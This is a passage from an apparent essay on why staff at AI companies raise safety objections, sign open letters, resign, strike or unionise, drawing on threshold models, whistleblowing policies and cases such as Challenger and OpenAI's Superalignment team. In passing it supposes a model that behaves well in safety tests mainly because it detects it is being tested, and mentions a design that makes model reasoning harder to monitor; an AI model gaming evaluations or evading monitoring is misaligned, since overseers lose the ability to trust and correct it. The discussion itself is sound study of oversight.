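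Instrumental reasons are more common in the table, but this may be because people with other reasons are less likely to state them publicly. People who want to influence the public explain themselves at length, while someone who leaves because she can no longer stand the work may tell only her family. Outsiders would hardly know if half of all safety-driven departures happened for that reason.

AIWI's collection of cases from AI and technology companies has the same bias. AIWI chose its 22 published cases from more than 70, so they don't show how often objectors succeed. In all six named cases, the person first raised the concern internally and then went outside, and some change at the company followed. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking Google to clarify its plans for a censored search engine in China before he resigned, and his campaign contributed to the project's end.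 He may have asked because he hoped to change the plan, or because he needed to know what he was part of before deciding whether to stay.

The other 16 cases are anonymous. In April 2025, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. That September, more than 30 current and former workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described sexual images of children that its chatbot had produced at users' request. Anonymous sources give up public credit and the extra credibility of a visible sacrifice, so fame is an unlikely motive. They also reduce their risk, so their anonymity can't show how much they would have been willing to lose. It also doesn't rule out a grudge, since an anonymous leak may seem the safest way for an angry employee to hurt her boss.

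None of the motive studies described here was designed to sample AI company staff, but a researcher could adapt their methods. She could show 1,000 employees the same open letter, tell a random half that it has a one in ten chance of changing policy and the rest that it has almost none, and ask each whether they would sign. If both halves believed her and signed equally often, most signers would have signed for some reason other than the chance of changing policy. She could then offer to add the employees' names to a sealed list that nobody would ever read. Those who accepted would gain little except knowing that they had signed.

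## How one objector becomes many

An employee thinking about signing an open letter usually wants to know who else has signed. The names already on the list can change every term in the rule pB + E + I > C.

The effect on C is the easiest to work out. Suppose managers plan to punish one signatory, chosen at random, by denying her $120,000 in promotions and shares. A researcher who signs alone is certain to lose the money. If 20 others have signed, her chance of losing it is one in 21, and her expected loss is about $5,700.

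Other people's signatures can raise or lower the chance that one more will change the outcome. If managers will give way when a letter reaches 50 names, the 50th signature changes their decision and any after that have no further effect. A researcher therefore has little instrumental reason to sign if she expects the letter to stall at ten names or to pass 50 without her.

*E* may be highest for the first person to speak up, though some people would rather speak as part of a group. *I* changes when enough colleagues act to change what the group expects of its members. In Akerlof and Kranton's terms, signing becomes part of the prescription for a responsible scientist at that company, and a researcher who doesn't sign may start to feel like an exception.

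### Participation thresholds

In a 1978 article, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter reduced all this to one number, a person's participation threshold, which is how many others must act before she will join. In the example, if pB, E and I together are worth $6,000 to the researcher, her threshold is 20, because her expected loss drops below $6,000 once 20 others have signed.

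Granovetter imagined 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before they will. The person with threshold 0 acts alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to act, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 act.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person with a threshold of 0 would still act, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to act first. One person would act instead of 100, even though the average threshold would be only 0.01 higher. An observer comparing the two groups would probably conclude that the first was full of rebels and the second had a single eccentric.

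In the model, everyone is equally visible and equally persuasive. In a real company, a researcher may see only her own team, and one colleague she admires may influence her more than 30 she has never met. Her threshold for resigning will also be much higher than her threshold for signing. Nobody has measured these thresholds at AI companies, and asking staff about them would be as unreliable as asking people whether they would report wrongdoing. The model can explain why a wave of dissent surprised everyone, but it can't predict when the next one will come.

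### Opinions people keep to themselves

Some silent employees are hiding their disagreement with the company. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social pressure. He used it to explain why the eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents. Many citizens had pretended to support governments they disliked, so each underestimated how many others were doing the same.

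Suppose 60 of 100 researchers privately want their company to slow down, and each would say so if she believed that at least 40 colleagues agreed. Because nobody says so, each guesses that only ten agree, and she takes the continuing silence as confirmation. Then two respected colleagues announce that most of the staff are worried. If the guesses rise to 50, all 60 have reason to speak, though none has changed her mind about the company.

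In two posts in September 2026, research leaders at Anthropic told colleagues and the public how concerned people at the company were about AI. After Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Nolan reports that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that senior staff tended to be more worried than junior staff. In his view, commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors explain why companies carry on regardless.

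Both men described their colleagues' beliefs as well as their own. Readers could suspect Coxon of wanting to justify his departure, but Hubinger and Marks still worked for Anthropic and had no such motive. A junior employee could also conclude it was safe to say these things, at least if her managers were already saying them.

The posts are weaker evidence that Anthropic's staff had been hiding their views. Hubinger had signed a public letter about the risks in July, and the company had long presented itself as worried about safety. Either man could also confirm the danger without agreeing with Coxon that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

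Social pressure can also work in the opposite direction. On a team that assumes the danger is real, a researcher who thinks it is exaggerated may outwardly agree. If managers prefer to promote people who share their fears, that could partly explain why senior employees are more worried.

### A letter that the employers endorsed

The letter Hubinger signed, "Pacing the Frontier", was published on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), 1,324 by early August, according to Willison, and later 1,386.

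John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it would help establish common knowledge (ABC11, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two researchers at rival companies may each want a slowdown and suspect that the other does too, but neither can rely on that until both have said so where the other can see it.

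OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI researcher who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with her chief executive. For her, C was probably close to zero, since appearing on a list with the chief scientist is unlikely to hurt a career, and it may have been negative.

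Some signatories still saw a risk in being named, or just disliked publicity. On launch day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. In the autumn of 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees had signed a letter warning that their employer's approach to AI would do "staggering damage" to democracy, jobs and the planet. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reports that those signatories were unnamed. The letters differ in many ways, but the greater anonymity at Amazon is what we would expect if people hide their names when they are arguing with their boss.

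Even with the employer's approval, most people did not sign. Zvi reprints a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared the list of signers with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Some of the others must have disagreed with the letter, but many had probably not read it, so not signing is weak evidence of their views.

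The wording also helped people with different views sign. Zvi praised the drafters for separating preparation from slowing down now, and for avoiding words such as "pause". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, complained that the letter softened the danger. He thought the phrase "emerging risks" would remind the public of recent hacking incidents, while signatories could take it to mean the end of humanity.

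Comments left by signatories show that people with different views signed the letter. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". The letter therefore made it common knowledge only that many insiders wanted the option to slow down.

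A few comments probably carried more risk than the signature. Swante Scholz wrote under his own name that he worried his company, Google, was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Some signers soon took the bigger step of leaving their companies. Coxon, Josh Engels, Bilal Chughtai and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, were all on the launch-day list and had left by late October.

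### OpenAI in November 2023

The most united action by AI staff was a demand to reinstate a fired CEO, and it had nothing to do with slowing AI development. OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday, 749 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, according to *OpenAI Basically Unionizes* (Wolfe, 2023). They wrote that the board had undermined "our mission and company" and was not competent to oversee OpenAI, and they demanded that it resign and reinstate Altman (OpenAI employees, 2023).

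Loyalty to Altman was one motive. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, reports that some signatories could have lost visas that depended on their jobs, and treats the risk they took as a sign of how strong that loyalty was.

Money was another reason to sign the petition. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but had not yet paid (Fortune, 2023). Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* estimated that an engineer with two years at the company could have sold about $8 million worth of shares. Fortune also repeated a claim that a venture capital firm had helped draft the petition.

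An employee who cared little about Altman or the share sale could still sign because she feared the company would collapse. Microsoft had offered a job to everyone who wanted to leave. If 700 of her colleagues went, she would be left with shares in a nearly empty company, so each new signature gave her more reason to sign.

These motives would lead to different behaviour. Staff who were loyal to Altman above all should have been happy to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs too. But they had little enthusiasm for moving there, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), partly because they expected to lose money. This suggests that money and the wish to save the company were stronger motives than loyalty. Worry about visas is harder to separate out, because the company's collapse would have endangered those as well. A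 researcher could try to separate the motives by comparing long-serving employees with those who had no shares to sell yet, but 97% of the staff signed the letter, so there was almost no variation to explain.

By then, social pressure alone may have led some people to sign, because the 21 who had not signed were easy to identify. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a board member to remove Altman, signed.

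The threat worked, and staff risked little by making it, because Microsoft's offer protected them if they had to carry it out and success would protect the value of their shares. A threat to quit unless the company slows down would differ because success could lower the value of those shares.

### Refusing military work

In 2018 Google's staff won a concession over Project Maven, a programme in which the company was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and roughly a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. It also pledged publicly not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

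The military found other contractors. US forces have reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that Google removed its pledge in February 2025. The employees changed their company's conduct for about seven years but did not stop the programme.

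Their successors have had less effect so far. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI then urged their companies to resist similar pressure in a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). A joint letter made sense because each company could otherwise tell its staff that the other was about to take the contract. More than 600 people signed (WrittenlyHub, *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*), but both companies made deals with the Pentagon.

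Some OpenAI employees criticised their company's deal under their own names. Leo Gao, who works on alignment, called the limits OpenAI had added "window dressing", and the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin said he did not think the deal was worth it. Both still worked at OpenAI in July, when they signed "Pacing the Frontier".

At Google, more than 600 employees opposed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use the company's Gemini models in classified work for "any lawful purpose". That is less than a sixth of the number who signed against Maven, even though the company has more than doubled in size since then. One explanation is that objecting had become riskier, since Google fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. Another is that objecting was less likely to work, because several competitors had accepted similar terms, which gave Google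 a stronger excuse to do the same.

American scientists tried a different method against President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. They promised to refuse the work themselves, whatever their universities decided. Many physicists thought the plan could not work and would speed up the arms race. In 1985 researchers at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting pledges neither to seek nor to accept money from the program. By May 1986 about 6,500 scientists had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

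The programme still had plenty of applicants, and its research went on. The government never built the shield Reagan had described, and it reorganised the programme in 1993, but cost, technical failures and the end of the Cold War are at least as likely as the pledge to explain this. The pledge may have mattered more as a signal, because the people best able to judge the idea were turning down money to work on it. That signal would have been strongest from signatories with no other funding, since those with other grants gave up little.

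### Promises that depend on other people

A conditional pledge binds a person only if enough others make the same promise. Such a pledge can get everyone to act in the version of Granovetter's example where one person acted and 99 waited. Suppose an organiser collects promises in secret and tells people that the promises take effect only once three have been made. The person with threshold 0 and the two with threshold 2 can all promise safely, because each will have two companions. When those three act, the person with threshold 3 joins them, and the rest follow until all 100 have acted.

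One Anthropic researcher said he would quit if large fractions of the staff at other companies felt as he did. He could sign a pledge like this, which might take effect only when 100 people at each of three companies had promised to leave. He would then not have to resign alone and watch his employer fall behind.

Keeping the promise is harder, because a signatory who would lose $2 million by resigning may back out once the total is reached. People who foresee this have less reason to trust the pledge. She may also have signed because she expected the total to stay far below 300, so that she would never have to resign. She is then like Brennan and Lomasky's voters, who can express a view freely because it is unlikely to decide anything. The organiser also has to keep the list from the employer. Pledges to do something smaller, such as refusing one task or staying at home for a day, would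 be easier to believe.

### Strikes and US labour law

Strikers hope to return to their jobs rather than give them up for good. In November 2026 Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that safety-minded employees who stay should organise as workers. He reported that the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was already supporting interested employees and looking into other ways of organising. Neither he nor his contacts expected employees to form official unions, which need majority support from the workforce or recognition from the employer. He thought they could rely on the legal protection for concerted activity, which is action that two or more employees take together.

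The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* that a company had acted illegally by firing seven non-union workers who walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

But the act excludes supervisors, and the Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy. A researcher who uses her own judgement to hire people or assign their work may therefore have no protection. Many of the senior people whose names would most help a campaign do this kind of work.

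The protest must also concern the employees' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workers can pursue those interests outside the company, for example by appealing to legislators, but that some causes are too remote from their jobs to be protected. Alexander suggests protesting first about AI systems that do AI research, because they would take researchers' jobs. That issue plausibly meets the requirement. He concedes that courts probably wouldn't accept human extinction as a workplace issue, since it would damage everything else just as much.

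US law generally does not protect partial strikes, in which people stay at work and draw their pay but refuse some of their tasks. Alexander does not discuss such strikes, but the rule affects his main example, in which OpenAI's managers order researchers to build a looped transformer, a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. If the researchers refused only that task, OpenAI could probably dismiss them lawfully. They would be safer walking out altogether, provided the dispute was about working conditions.

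A company may hire permanent replacements during a strike over pay or conditions, but strikers who ask to return have a right to be recalled when suitable jobs open up. That is slightly more protection than Alexander describes in warning that a company can replace strikers and then fire them because their jobs are filled. Still, a right to return in a year or two might be of little use to an AI researcher, and Alexander puts more trust in the bad publicity that would follow if a company fired dozens of scarce researchers.

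He also says an organisation could, without striking, insist that companies hire independent evaluators by a set date, as they promised in September 2026, or publish how much computing power they use for safety. He argues that staff who already trust their executives might have a reason to join, because companies struggle to make credible promises when nobody inside can enforce them.

### Agreements between rival workforces

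Alexander's most ambitious idea is for employees to coordinate with staff at rival companies, to counter the excuse that a competitor will do the work anyway. In his example, Altman says OpenAI must build the looped transformer before Anthropic does. OpenAI's staff call their counterparts at Anthropic, who agree to strike if Anthropic builds it. Each company can then hold back without fearing that the other will race ahead.

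Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down. Alexander says that unions face less scrutiny, which is true within limits. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court protected unions that act in their own interest and do not combine with non-labour groups. Four years later, in *Allen Bradley*, it ruled against an electricians' union that had joined with manufacturers and contractors to shut out competitors. An agreement between two groups of staff would therefore be much safer if their chief executives had not quietly arranged it.

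Even without the executives, the agreement might fall outside the exemption, which exists to protect workers' interests in matters such as pay and conditions. The two workforces would be agreeing to block a research method because it endangers the public, and a court might have to decide whether the exemption covers that. Alexander accepts that his example may be on the border of legality. He is still enthusiastic because he thinks the publicity would help and a court case might last longer than the time left before AGI, though the employees would have to pay the lawyers.

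AI researcher Mo Abu Baker suggested a larger strike the same month in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026). Technical staff at all the major companies would stop work for two weeks to a month and spend the time lobbying for an international pause. US law would probably protect this strike less well than one over working conditions, because its purpose would be to influence governments.

Abu Baker argues that the US could slow down for about a month without losing its lead to China. A commenter pointed out that a leading Chinese model released in October had reached a level that American models first passed in April. By that comparison the lead is about six months, so a month's strike would use up about a sixth of it if work stopped completely and Chinese staff did not join in.

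He would prefer capabilities staff to take part, but thinks a strike by safety staff alone would have a considerable effect because companies need alignment research to make their models usable. Such a strike could also backfire if safety testers stop work and the company still releases its next model on schedule, since the only effect would be the loss of the tests.

### Would organised staff want restraint?

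Organised employees might use their power to speed up AI development. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* compares AI staff with fossil fuel workers, police officers and dockers, whose unions can want things that are bad for everyone else, and expects unions at AI companies to favour aggressive commercialisation. This concern is worth taking seriously because OpenAI's staff united in 2023 to bring back a chief executive and rescue a share sale.

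Another online discussion, *Unions for AI safety?*, raises two further problems. Workers commonly take action over their own safety but much less often over harms to others, such as pollution. And companies that come to see safety-minded people as troublemakers who slow everything down may stop hiring them, and the damage would outlast the dispute.

The scientists who refused missile-defence money and the Google employees who opposed Maven show that technical workers sometimes organise over harm to strangers. But both groups asked for one kind of work to stop. Most of the employees who signed against Maven could have kept the same jobs afterwards, whereas a pause in AI development would interrupt the work of the people demanding it. Alexander's plan to start with automation avoids part of this problem by appealing to colleagues who fear for their jobs, though they might settle for generous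 redundancy pay.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

The most advanced attempt to form a union at a frontier AI company is in London. In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite as their representatives. They wanted Google to end Israel's and the US military's use of its AI, restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Campaigners also considered "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work likely to improve products such as Gemini.

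Among the CWU's existing members at the company, 98% backed the bid to unionise. Some headlines described this as a vote by the staff, but Fortune (2026) reported that employees in general had not voted. The result is therefore weak evidence about the thresholds of employees who haven't joined a union.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). After the talks failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports a complaint by the CWU's John Chadfield that management treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened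 to staff on both sides.

Sofia Liguori was part of the campaign before she resigned in October over military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her reasons with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that she felt too ashamed of working for Google to stay, an identity-based reason. But she also published an employment contract that banned researchers from criticising Google DeepMind for life. Steinhorn reports that the company is now considering amending such contracts. If it does, Liguori's departure will have lowered C for the people she left behind.

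The remaining organisers have tried another way to lower the risk of joining. Two of them told Steinhorn anonymously that they were inspired by a leaderless Serbian student movement. If nobody is in charge, managers have no obvious person to punish. But colleagues also can't see who has joined, so a well-known researcher's support does less to bring in others.

At the start of December the organisers expected a ballot soon. If they win, the unions will negotiate for about 1,200 people. Management argues that this would not entitle them to bargain over which contracts the company accepts, and UK law largely supports that view, because compulsory recognition normally covers only pay, hours and holidays. The staff would therefore have to persuade Google to grant them a right to refuse military work, and their best argument is that they would be hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that the company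 worries so much about losing researchers that it has not laid anyone off in years.

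## How the organisation encourages or suppresses objections

Most objections at AI companies start with one person who notices a problem and tells a manager, and they never become letters, strikes or union campaigns. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model behaves well in safety tests mainly because it detects that it is being tested. What happened to the last person who complained may affect whether she reports this at all. If she does, whether her finding delays the release depends on what else she knows, whom she is allowed to tell, who has to reply and who can stop the work.

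### Who sees the problem

AI companies divide information between teams, partly to protect secrets. The evaluator knows about the test but may not know whether the company's other safeguards work. Suppose she thinks two later safeguards would each miss dangerous behaviour one time in ten, so that both would miss it one time in 100. An engineer on another team knows his colleagues have switched off one of these safeguards, so the true figure is one in ten. Delaying the release would then prevent ten times as much expected harm as she thinks. She therefore underestimates B, and the engineer does too, because he assumes her test was sound.

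Employees often can't tell whether their own company follows its safety framework, the document that explains how it will measure and limit catastrophic risks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, recommend that outsiders check compliance, and suggest giving staff a lightly redacted report under a confidentiality agreement. They cite evidence that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, but warn that employees may also censor themselves.

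A company can also make reporting compulsory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a hypothetical US government project to build AGI. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power used in training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. An evaluator who must file a report every quarter isn't accusing anyone when she includes bad news, so C is lower. For emergencies, the paper suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.

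### Why people who see a problem stay silent

The management scholar Amy Edmondson studies psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior. Her 1996 study of eight hospital units found more recorded medication errors on units whose nurses thought well of their manager and of one another. She had expected the best-run units to make the fewest errors. She attributed the result to nurses on those units being more willing to report errors.

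Edmondson then studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. In a 1999 article she reported that teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss mistakes, and that such teams performed better. This was a correlation, so success may also have made some teams feel safe. Still, her hospital result is a good reason not to judge an AI company by how many safety concerns its staff raise, because a company with five reports a year may have few problems or may have employees who are afraid to report them.

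Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described in 2000 how silence can spread through a whole organisation. Managers who dislike criticism and assume they know best tend to centralise decisions and provide no way for bad news to reach them. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom had at least once kept an important concern from their boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship. About a quarter thought speaking up would be futile, and roughly as many feared punishment.

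Employees may keep quiet because they fear the consequences of objecting, which raises C, or because they think objecting is futile, which lowers p. A company that addresses only one of these may hear no more objections than before. Suppose an employee would value a change of plan at $100,000, has a 1% chance of getting it by objecting, and expects to lose $3,000 in goodwill and prospects if she does. If E and I are zero, she keeps quiet, because pB is only $1,000 and C is $3,000. A promise of no retaliation that halves C to $1,500 doesn't change her decision. If managers instead become willing to listen and her chance rises to 5%, pB is $5,000 and she objects, even without the promise.

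In a study of ethical concerns in software work, insecure personal circumstances and employers' incentives limited what people could do about their concerns. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve them. For the study, *It's about power*, David Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21. The participants came from five continents, and many worked outside the large technology companies. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. The sample was not representative, so the study can't show how common these obstacles are. It does suggest that training engineers to recognise ethical problems will achieve little if they have no power to fix them.

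### Whom an employee may tell

A company's reporting lines affect p, because some recipients can act on a complaint and others can't. They also affect C, because an employee takes a larger risk if her complaint goes to the person it is about.

OpenAI has the most detailed published policy of the three companies. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff should normally raise safety worries in ordinary discussions about research and launches. If that fails or feels unsafe, they can go to the Compliance team directly, or anonymously through the Integrity Line, a reporting service. Compliance consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or a safety committee of the board.

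OpenAI treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. When someone reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. An "AI Safety Concern" does not lead to a formal investigation. Compliance checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and may close the matter if they did. It tells an anonymous reporter when the review is over, but OpenAI warns that she may not be satisfied.

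The evaluator can report misconduct if a manager intentionally broke a safety policy by approving the model. If he read her results and decided that the risk was acceptable, she probably has only a safety concern. The company says that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true, and no company could reopen every decision that someone disliked. But the review checks how managers reached a decision, so p may stay low for an employee who thinks that well-informed managers made the wrong one.

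Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that it was published in December 2025. A month earlier, the company had told a Future of Life Institute survey that its whistleblowing policy was not public (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Google DeepMind had published nothing comparable by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), though Google has a general code of conduct.

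| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the published policy covers | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the safety framework | No AI-specific policy published by January 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Compliance, which can pass them to executives or the board's safety committee | Under the 2025 framework, the Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board if the report concerns that officer | Under Google's general code, a manager, human resources or a compliance helpline |
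| Can reports be anonymous? | Yes | Yes | No AI-specific terms published |
| What the company owes in return | For misconduct, normally an update within 30 days; for safety concerns, notice that the review is over | Under the 2025 framework, an investigation | No AI-specific terms published |

California's SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates for staff who use it. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy did not include these updates, though the company may provide them in practice.

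AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company and found that it fully or partly met eight of the group's 13 recommendations. But the policy offers no route of appeal, and AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of the company's lawyers and executives. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. The group campaigns on this issue and supports whistleblowers, so it probably hears mostly from people with bad experiences.

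AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally. It cites research that found internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that people who report internally can face retaliation, but not that they are more likely to face it than people who report externally. If 95% of whistleblowers reported internally, they would make up 95% of retaliation cases even if both groups faced the same risk.

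OpenAI's policy lets staff report to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company, but treats an unauthorised disclosure to anyone else as misconduct. An independent evaluator such as METR is not a public authority, so a researcher who talks to METR needs to know exactly what the company has authorised. When OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, he and the company disagreed about what it had authorised.

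### Engineers who spoke up and lost the argument

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, objected to launching Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected freezing weather, and the engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. In a conference call, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

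One NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's team then left the call to talk privately, and two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

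The engineers had raised their objection with people who could have stopped the launch. Boisjoly later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove that a launch was safe, but that night NASA wanted proof that it was unsafe. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' objection.

The engineers' evidence also looked weaker than it was. They concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, including one that had launched on a warm day, so the effect of temperature was hard to see. When the commission looked at every flight, it found damage on all four launched at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. A chart of all the flights might have raised p that evening.

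In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that people at NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to regard O-ring damage as acceptable because one flight after another had succeeded despite it. In her view, the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. The evaluator's colleagues at the AI company may similarly think her finding is normal if the last four models also recognised their tests and caused no disaster after release.

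An AI company can change who bears the burden of proof. If the evaluator has to show that the model is dangerous, an inconclusive test favours release. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints at which a project may continue only if its developers present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the next stage is safe enough. An inconclusive test would then favour waiting, which would raise the evaluator's p without giving her more authority.

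Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so his superior signed it. A required signature gives the signer little power if someone else can sign instead. After McDonald told the commission what had happened, Thiokol demoted him. Members of Congress protested, and the company later put him in charge of redesigning the boosters.

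### OpenAI's Superalignment team

An objector may also lose influence because managers control the resources she needs to make her case. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find breakthroughs to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us", as quoted by Fortune. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

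The promised computing power would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. If the total had increased tenfold, the share would have fallen from 20% to 2%. Fortune later reported that the team didn't receive even the promised amount.

Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments, and the results can persuade colleagues who would dismiss a general worry. When managers turn down a request for computing power, they lower p for objections that nobody has made yet. Even managers who don't oppose safety research may do this, because a product team can usually say what next month's launch will earn, while a safety team often can't say what its experiment will find.

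Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". OpenAI dissolved his team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic that month to do similar work.

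A better reporting channel would probably not have kept Leike at OpenAI. He led a team and could already put his case to the leadership, but the same leaders set the budget, and nobody above them had to rule on the dispute. His move to Anthropic suggests that he mainly wanted to get the research done, which is an instrumental reason.

The board created its Safety and Security Committee later that month, with Sam Altman as a member. A chief executive on such a committee helps judge complaints about his own decisions. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that he left it in September. The reorganised committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. Leike's criticism may have contributed to these changes, but several other people were also criticising the company at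 the time.

### David Robinson's comparison with nuclear power

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI at the start of October 2026, thought that new rules and laws would not be enough. "We need to talk about culture," he wrote in an essay for The Atlantic, which Zvi quotes. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for over three years and led the drafting of its current safety framework, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes (*בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*).

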